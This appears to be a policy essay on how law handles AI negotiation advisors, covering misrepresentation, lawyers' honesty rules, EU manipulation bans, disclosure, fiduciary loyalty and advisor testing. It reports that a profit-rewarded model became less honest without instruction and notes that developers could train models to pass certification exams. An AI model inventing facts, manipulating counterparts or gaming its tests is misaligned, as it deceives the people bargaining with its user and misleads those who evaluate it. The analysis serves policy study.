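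Companies have already tried to use the difference between a tool and an agent to their advantage. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes how Air Canada tried to escape liability for misinformation its website's chatbot gave a customer by arguing that the chatbot was more than a tool. The tribunal called the chatbot part of the airline's website. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar argument for the opposite purpose, hoping that a court would treat what a trading program knew as its user's own knowledge. If a court accepted that reasoning for an advisor, it could treat the van seller as knowing about a gearbox recall that her chatbot had found but never mentioned.

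Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has stopped developers and users of AI systems from defending themselves by blaming the system for the harm, PYMNTS reports. The seller could still argue that she did nothing wrong. A contract between her and the AI company about who pays for mistakes would not bind the buyer.

AI advisors may also change when courts consider it reasonable for a buyer to trust a seller's claim. According to Korobkin and colleagues, courts are more willing to protect a consumer who had no way to evaluate a claim, and even more so if the speaker posed as an expert. A private seller whose chatbot writes like a mechanic might therefore take on more liability than she realizes. But if the buyer had a chatbot that could have checked the claim in a minute, the seller's lawyer could argue that he should have used it, so easy access to AI advice could weaken legal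 protection for people who don't use it.

Few buyers would sue in any case. Suppose the seller raises the price of the van by $800 by inventing a rival buyer, and the real buyer has a 1 in 20 chance of finding out and getting the $800 back. The lie earns the seller $800 and costs her $40 on average. A court would have to order her to pay more than $16,000 to make the lie unprofitable. Her saved conversations with the chatbot could make the lie easier to prove, but only if the buyer is already suspicious enough to sue.

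### The rule for lawyers

American lawyers have a stricter duty. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt in their own versions, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to others while representing a client. A lawyer can be disciplined for breaking the rule even if nobody believed the statement or lost money. However, under the official comment, reprinted in Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, estimates of value and intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact, so lawyers may also bluff about a client's limit. California's newer version makes the same exception, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco.

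The word "knowingly" in the rule on truthfulness matters most when software does the drafting. State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* explains that a lawyer breaks the rule only by actually knowing a statement is false, not by being careless. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) describes Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who handles company acquisitions with Claude. The night before one deal was due to close, the other side's lawyers demanded new terms. Within minutes, Claude found that two of the demands contradicted statements those lawyers had already confirmed, and that a third would have weakened their own client's protection. Claude also drafts replies in Shapiro's name and style for him to review. If it had misread the contract and he had sent the error unchecked, he would not have knowingly made a false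 statement, though separate professional rules on competence and supervision might still apply.

Rule 4.1 doesn't bind clients, private sellers or AI companies. Under Washington's comments, a lawyer can ordinarily avoid assisting a client's fraud by withdrawing, and must sometimes disown a document already sent. An AI advisor has no such obligation, and the user can ask another chatbot if the first one refuses.

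AI companies could adopt the lawyers' rule voluntarily. Their advisors would draft "I can't go below $10,800" on request, but would draft "someone is coming at six with cash" only if the user had said it was true. An advisor would usually have to take the user's word, so the rule would stop lies the advisor invents more often than lies the user tells it. Companies that adopted the rule would also lose some customers, since people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments preferred dishonest agents.

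### Pressure without a lie

Asking the buyer how many customers will still be there on Tuesday involves no false statement, so misrepresentation law doesn't cover it. Duress covers improper threats that leave the victim no reasonable alternative, such as a threat of violence, and can cover a threat to break an existing contract once the victim depends on it. Undue influence protects people who are dominated by a negotiator they depend on. A van buyer who has never met the seller and could rent another van for Monday would have trouble using either doctrine.

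Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if a technique noticeably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

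The Act covers companies that make advisors and dealers who use them for work, but its duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons. If the private van seller's advisor suggests the line about the customers, only its maker could be responsible, and the maker would have strong defenses. In the earlier example, the line cost the buyer $386, which a regulator might not consider significant harm, and the seller chose to send it. The maker may also not have intended the advisor to manipulate anyone. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that a model rewarded only for its own profit became less honest even though it was not instructed to deceive, so a ban on purposeful techniques could miss a tactic that emerged from training.

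The ban seems better suited to a company that uses the same system on thousands of people, such as a lender that uses an AI advisor to identify desperate borrowers and show its salespeople how to frighten them. Regulators could examine the system's instructions and suggestions in bulk, whereas the van buyer has only one message as evidence. They would still have to distinguish manipulation from hard bargaining. Offering a poor person bad terms takes advantage of their situation but doesn't necessarily impair their reasoning.

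### Who has to disclose an AI

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has also required AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A California law from 2019 similarly forbids misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. Both can apply to a delegate, but the van seller's advisor interacts with her, not the buyer, so neither gives him a right to know that she is using it.

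The Act requires makers of AI systems to mark generated text so that software can detect it, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Marking would rarely help the buyer, because a 20-word text message has little room for a detectable mark and the seller can remove the mark by rewording the message.

Legislators could require negotiators to disclose that they use an AI advisor, but the experiments on disclosure give them reasons to hesitate, since it may intimidate some counterparts and make others resent the user. Limiting the duty to businesses would avoid some of the problem. A private seller who looked up prices with a chatbot would not have to disclose it, while a dealer whose system tracks each customer's likely limit would have to say that it does so. That would tell the buyer what he needs to guard against, unlike a general statement that the dealer used AI.

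### Personalized prices and inferred facts

Since November 2025, New York has enforced a law requiring businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. EU consumer law has had a similar requirement for online sales since May 2022. Neither law caps the price. Both are written for prices set by software, but a dealer's AI advisor may read the buyer's messages and suggest $11,500, which a salesperson then types. The dealer could argue that a person set that price, so the disclosure rule doesn't apply. Private sellers have no such duty in either place because they are not businesses.

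Restricting the data itself is a stronger measure, but it did not reliably help customers in Dubé and Misra's simulations of take-it-or-leave-it prices.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an inference about an identifiable person is personal data. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, which probably include selling one's own van, but it still applies to companies that provide the tools. If a seller pastes a buyer's messages into a chatbot, the company that runs it may therefore have to tell the buyer what it does with them, unless an exception applies, such as when telling him would take disproportionate effort. The buyer can also ask to see his data, but he would first have to know which chatbot the seller used, and the company might be unable to identify him from a first name in someone else's conversation.

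California's privacy law also covers inferences, but only those made by larger businesses and a few others. All of these rules protect people least when they most need it in a private sale, which is while they are bargaining. If an advisor guesses from a buyer's address that he is rich, and he pays more as a result, a right to see the data a month later won't lower the price he paid.

### What the company owes its user

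The van seller might expect her advisor to be on her side, as a lawyer would be. In American law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's agreement and under their control. Agents owe their principals loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) applies this law to AI. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that when an AI system makes purchases for a customer, the company providing it could be the customer's agent, which would make the company liable to the customer.

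That argument works better for delegates than for advisors, because a legal agent can commit its principal to a deal, while an advisor only suggests what to say. An AI advisor is more like a financial adviser, who can owe duties to a client without making trades. But regulators have yet to decide who would owe those duties when the adviser is software. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) asks whether an AI that recommends trades gives "investment advice" under US law and, if so, whether the adviser is its developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it.

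People who use an advisor can also lose protections that people who use a delegate have. An American model law on electronic transactions lets customers reverse a purchase when an automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, as Stanford Law School explains in a later part of the same series. Reading a suggested message before sending it helps protect the user from bad suggestions, but it also gives them that chance, so they are responsible for any bad suggestions they miss.

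In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors and lawyers learn their clients' secrets and know far more than their clients do, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must keep those secrets and not use them against the client. Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position. His idea fits negotiation advisors better than it fits the social networks he had in mind, because a user tells an advisor the worst deal she would accept so that it can help her.

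Lina Khan and David Pozen challenged Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders and that a business that profits from its users' data and attention cannot also put those users first. They also worried that the label would make companies seem trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reforms such as limiting the companies' market power. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while pursuing profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority, and that lawmakers could pursue other reforms as well. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog defended a related duty of loyalty that would bar companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

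The disagreement depends partly on how the company makes money. An advisor sold by subscription has a modest conflict of interest, since a user who gets good deals will probably renew. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale has a much larger conflict, since it can earn more by telling the van seller to accept $10,000 when she would do better to hold out. A duty of loyalty would forbid that advice, but she would have trouble proving a breach, because accepting $10,000 is reasonable advice in many sales and the bias would show only across thousands of them.

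Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make such systems visible and ensure that someone is liable for them. Advisors are somewhat easier to monitor than delegates because a person reads each suggestion they write.

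Loyalty to the user also does not protect the counterpart. An advisor bound only by loyalty would suggest the line about the buyer's customers whenever it expected the line to work. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty but must also follow Rule 4.1, and an advisor would need a similar limit on what it does for its user.

If one company advises both people in a negotiation, it owes loyalty to two users who want different prices. Human lawyers generally avoid representing both sides. A ban on advising both sides would be impractical for a chatbot used by millions, because the company may not know that two of its users are bargaining with each other. A duty to keep each user's secrets is easier to meet, since the company can keep the two conversations separate.

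### Norms that AI companies are writing

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, adds that the company was considering how often an AI should check in with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other AI systems without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having the user sign a document confirming the AI's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The information came from people close to Anthropic, which declined to comment.

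All this concerns delegates, whereas an advisor already checks in before every message, which takes the user's time and sometimes leads the user to reject good suggestions. A signed mandate could still be useful if it set out what the advisor may draft. For example, a seller's mandate might bar the advisor from mentioning her limit or inventing facts. Explicit rules can work, as the strict ban on misreporting did in Köbis and colleagues' dice experiment. But Legal Futures points out that developers haven't made following rules a priority when training general models, and signing a mandate doesn't change what a model has learned. The buyer also couldn't see or enforce a mandate between the seller and the AI company.

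Anthropic's book-trading experiment gives some evidence of how much users would lose under a norm of considering the other side. The company told half of the delegates for 201 employees to be ruthless, and the other half to also try to get everyone a book they liked. Some cooperative delegates accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that nobody would go without, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report. Yet the ruthless delegates did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, Colliander reports. Upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus helped six times as much.

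If this held for advisors, people would lose far less by having a considerate advisor than a weak one. But the employees were swapping books they were giving away, and many trades probably suited both sides. In a sale where only the price is open, each dollar conceded to the buyer out of consideration reduces the seller's gain by a dollar. It is hard to define a "fair outcome" there for an advisor that knows only its own user's limit. Lawyers mostly avoid the problem because their rules restrict what they may say and leave the split to the parties.

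### Access to good advice

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran MIT's AI negotiation competition and is now at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that the gap in bargaining power could grow if people with the most resources get the strongest models. The evidence that equal tools would close this gap comes only from experiments such as Rana's.

Courts, libraries or legal aid groups could offer a good advisor for free, perhaps for rent disputes and medical bills, where a person often faces an organization with far more experience. The free advisor would need enough computing power to match what the other side pays for, or it would narrow the gap without closing it. It would also need to ask users good questions, because people in the Camry experiment differed widely in how well they instructed the same model.

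Access to AI help is of little use if the other side won't deal with buyers who use it. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) asks whether car dealers should be free to refuse to negotiate with a customer's AI agent or to restrict the information it receives. Kern put the question to the chief executive of CarEdge, which sells such an agent and so has a stake in the answer. People who use an AI only as an advisor mostly avoid the problem, because the dealer receives ordinary messages from the customer and has no agent to refuse. Requiring people to disclose their advisors would remove that advantage unless dealers were also banned from turning them away.

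Older laws offer other ways to help the weaker side. Korobkin and colleagues note that employers and unions must bargain in good faith, which rules out take-it-or-leave-it offers, and that courts must approve most divorce agreements and some settlements with sailors. Many US jurisdictions let people cancel a purchase from a telemarketer or door-to-door salesperson within several days. A similar right for customers who bargain with a business that uses an AI advisor would give them time to ask their own chatbot about the deal. The business would probably charge a little more because it would have to wait to be sure of the sale.

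None of this creates a better outside option for a supplier with only one customer.

### Testing advisors before people rely on them

Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client.

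Such a test of an advisor could reuse methods from earlier experiments. An examiner could check its estimates against simulated sellers with known limits, and ask it the same salary question for a man and a woman with identical backgrounds. To test loyalty, the examiner could run the same negotiation with and without a sponsor or a sales commission and compare the advice. To test honesty, the examiner could count how often the advisor drafts a specific false claim that the user never supplied.

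Exams for software have problems that exams for brokers do not. A company may replace its model every few months, and a certificate for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Developers could also train their models specifically to pass the exam. Testers could reduce both problems by checking random samples of suggestions from real conversations after release, but those conversations contain users' negotiating limits and secrets, which testing for loyalty could expose.

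The table matches each safeguard with the harm it addresses. Where it lists no evidence, nobody appears to have tested the safeguard on people with advisors.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation law | False claims about facts | Long use in court; none on AI-drafted messages | Victims rarely find out, and bluffs about limits stay legal |
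| Lawyers' honesty rule, extended to advisors | Invented facts in drafts | Strict written bans on lying reduced models' cheating in a dice task | Users can lie to their advisor or switch to a less honest one |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Pressure that bypasses reasoning | None; manipulative tactics added little in Akbulut and colleagues' tests | Requires significant harm and exempts private users |
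| Telling the counterpart about an advisor | Hidden one-sided help | Mixed: may intimidate some people and antagonize others | Could weaken the people it should protect |
| Notice of personalized prices | Prices based on personal data | None for haggling | Businesses only; no limit on the price |
| Data protection rights | Wrong or intrusive inferences | None for bargaining | The buyer must know which company holds his data |
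| Duty of loyalty to the user | Advice that serves the provider | None; a breach is hard to see in a single deal | Does not protect the counterpart |
| Signed mandates and considerate norms | Advice that exceeds the user's wishes or harms others | Considerate delegates lost only 0.02 points in book trades | The counterpart can't enforce them, and price-only deals may cost the user more |
| Free or shared advisors | Unequal access | The gap nearly closed when both sides had ChatGPT | Someone has to pay; outside options stay unequal |
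| Independent tests | Weak, biased or disloyal advice | Laboratory tests already find such faults | Results go out of date, and checks on real use expose secrets |
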